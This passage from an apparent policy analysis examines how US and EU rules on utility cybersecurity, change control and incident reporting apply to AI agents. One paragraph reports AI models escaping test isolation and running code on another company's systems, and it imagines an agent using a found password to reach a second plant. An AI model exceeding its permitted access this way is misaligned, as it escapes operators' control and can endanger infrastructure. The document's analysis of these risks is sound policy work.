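Auditors may look more closely at AI agents in 2027. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC mentions the emergence of AI in the security section of its audit priorities. The priorities include R6 of CIP-004-7, which covers access to protected information, but not R4 or R5, which cover granting and revoking access to systems. An agent that sends protected information to a vendor therefore seems more likely to attract questions than one with an overly broad login, though regional auditors can still choose what to examine at each company.

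### Changes without a change request

CIP-010 requires companies to record a baseline of each covered system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise any departure from the baseline and check that the security controls still work. This suits software that changes only when an engineer installs a new version.

An agent can change while its baseline stays the same. A vendor may replace the model behind an unchanged product name, or switch on a feature in a product the utility approved years ago. An employee may connect an approved agent to another data source, or an administrator may give its read-only account write access. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that any of these changes may never enter the utility's change queue. Even when one does, the ticket may show only that a product went from version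 10.0 to 10.1, not that agents can now act through it.

The changes and much of the evidence in the table below come from Ampyx Cyber. The second column is an interpretation of CIP-010, and the tests are the ones a utility would have run before first connecting the agent.

| Change | Would the baseline show it? | Tests to repeat | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Not if the vendor hosts the model | Replay, simulator with faults, a period in shadow mode | Model ID and date, release notes, results, decision to keep it or roll back |
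| New instructions | Probably not | Replay and simulator | Old and new text, author, approver |
| Added connector or data source | Only if it installs software or opens a port | False instructions planted in the new source; simulator with the source wrong or missing | Connection diagram, permitted destinations, record of data flows |
| New account or wider permission | No | Hardware in the loop, including attempts to exceed the permission | Owner, approval, permissions before and after |
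| Fewer human approvals | No | Shadow mode for every decision that no longer needs approval | Workflow settings, approver's role, sign-off |
| New vendor feature | The product's version number at most | Comparison of the tool list with the last approved one; all six tests if the agent can now write | Contract terms on notice, feature list, way to disable it |
| Software update on the utility's computers | Yes | Hardware in the loop | Source, signature or hash, installation record |

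Frequent model updates make some of these tests hard to complete because each new version restarts the count of clean trials. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, an agent that makes 24 decisions a day completes only about 24 × 91 = 2,184 shadow-mode trials per version. Even if none of its proposals are harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful proposals is 3/2,184 = 0.14%, which would mean 12 harmful actions a year.

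The utility can repeat the simulator trials for each model version, which is much faster. It can also ask the vendor for a fixed model version with a stated end date, advance notice of its replacement, and time to run both versions. A small utility may not have the bargaining power to get those terms. A utility that can't get them should keep the agent away from anything that writes to the plant.

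### Water utilities in the United States

The town's pump would fall outside all of these standards, because US water utilities have no equivalent of NERC CIP. Their main federal duty in this area comes from America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, which requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience, including the security of their electronic and automated systems, and to prepare an emergency response plan. They must review the assessment at least every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so.

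The Act would apply to the town in the example, which draws 300 m³ an hour, or 7.2 million litres a day. At 400 litres per person, that is enough for 18,000 people. Systems of that size had to certify their latest assessments by 30 June 2026. If the town connected an agent in January 2027, it would not have to certify an assessment that covers the agent until 2031. The Act also doesn't specify who may have access to a pump, how to test a change or what to monitor. In 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

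New York ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report all their uses of AI, and how they govern them, by 16 November 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. The state's regulators warned that growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). An inventory like this could show which utilities have connected agents to SCADA systems or data historians, at least on the date of the report.

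### The EU's rules on safety components

The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI according to its purpose. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity, gas, heating or water supply. Vendors of such systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, design for logging and human oversight, and show that the systems are accurate and secure. Utilities will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems and keep their logs for at least six months.

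These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The tank's agent may or may not count as a safety component. The Act's definition includes components that perform a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property. Its recitals describe safety components as ones that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, and give water pressure monitoring as an example. An agent that watches for a low tank fits this description well, but one that changes the pump's start level to save power fits it less well, even though it could do more damage.

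The Act handles changes more directly than CIP-010. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which can include a change in its purpose. A utility that turns a general-purpose model into a safety component can also take on the vendor's duties. An engineer who quickly builds an agent from an open-source tool server may not expect these duties.

### Is an agent's mistake a cyber incident?

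If an agent with valid permissions mistakenly holds a pump off or cuts a power station's output, whether anyone has to report it depends on whether the rule defines a reportable incident by its cause or its effect. The last column gives the likely answer under each definition, but these answers are not rulings.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Would the mistake count? |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-008-6 (US grid) | A malicious act or suspicious event that compromises or disrupts covered systems, or attempts to | Probably not, once the company has ruled out an attack |
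| Form OE-417 (US electricity) | Various emergencies, including the loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour | Yes, if the effect is large enough |
| CIRCIA, a proposed US rule | A substantial incident that jeopardises systems or data "without lawful authority" | Probably not, if the agent stayed within its permissions |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | A significant disruption of services or data, malicious or not | Yes, if it is severe enough |
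| AI Act (EU), for high-risk systems | Among other harms, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, if it is that severe |

Reporting deadlines also differ. Under CIP-008-6, companies must report the most serious incidents within one hour of identifying them. The CIRCIA rule, still a proposal in October 2026, would allow 72 hours and would cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours. The warning must indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act, so companies can also use it to report an honest mistake.

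An agent that exceeds its permissions is a harder case. According to Ampyx Cyber, models in an internal OpenAI test got round their isolation in July 2026 and ran code on the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had authorised the test, but not access to Hugging Face's computers. If a utility's agent found an engineer's password and used it to reach a second plant, the phrase "without lawful authority" might well apply, even though nobody intended an attack.

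The US definitions of a reportable incident were written for intrusions, and they yield few reports even of those. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* cites NERC's count of 16 reports in the first four years of CIP-008-6, none of which was classed as an actual compromise or disruption. If the definitions continue to exclude harmful mistakes by agents, each utility may have to discover the same faults for itself. In the first hours, however, a utility often can't tell a mistake from a stolen login, so it would be safest to treat an unexplained command as suspicious until the decision record shows where it came from.

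### New rules, or better use of the old ones

NAES, a company that serves the power industry, argues that AI should meet the same compliance standards as any other tool that affects reliability, and that the main test is whether a company can govern, trace and review its use. Much of CIP-004, CIP-005 and CIP-013 supports this view. An unapproved connector or an overly broad login is already a problem under access rules, whether a person or an AI agent uses it.

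Utilities also have many rules to follow. The US Government Accountability Office counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies, as Ampyx Cyber reports, and energy companies complain that they must report the same incident several times. New standards also take years to come into force. FERC ordered NERC to write the internal monitoring standard in January 2023, and the standard's last phase takes effect in October 2031. A standard that described today's agents in detail would probably be obsolete before it took effect.

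NERC is less confident that the present standards are enough. Soo Jin Kim, one of its vice presidents, said the operating environment is "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development", in remarks published by the American Public Power Association. Kim was particularly concerned about equipment outside the medium- and high-impact rules. NERC (2026) expects AI to be one of three subjects that take up most of its standards work over the next three years. However, AI was not among the most pressing risks in the survey behind NERC's review of its CIP standards. Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* (2026) shows the targeting of AI tools in 18th place, an entry that covers attacks on AI but not mistakes made by AI.

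The International Society of Automation (2025) proposes "bright-line criteria" for which uses of AI are acceptable in industrial control systems. Such criteria would spare each utility from deciding alone what counts as a safety decision. But they could prohibit a harmless use, or be out of date within a year if they named particular kinds of model.

The better case for new rules is that the existing CIP standards don't require evidence that an agent's decisions are safe. They cover who may send a command and whether the installed software has changed. A few amendments would close most of this gap for large electricity companies. They could treat a hosted model's version as part of the baseline, require new tests when an agent's behaviour or permissions change, and make companies report serious harm from automated decisions even when it was unintended.

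Amending NERC CIP would not help water utilities. A short federal rule could cover only agents that can write to plant equipment. It could require a named owner, enforced limits, a tested way to stop the agent and a report of any serious harm. The rule would add no requirements for a utility whose agent only reads an exported copy of yesterday's data. A utility that couldn't afford to comply would have good reason not to give an agent control of its pumps.
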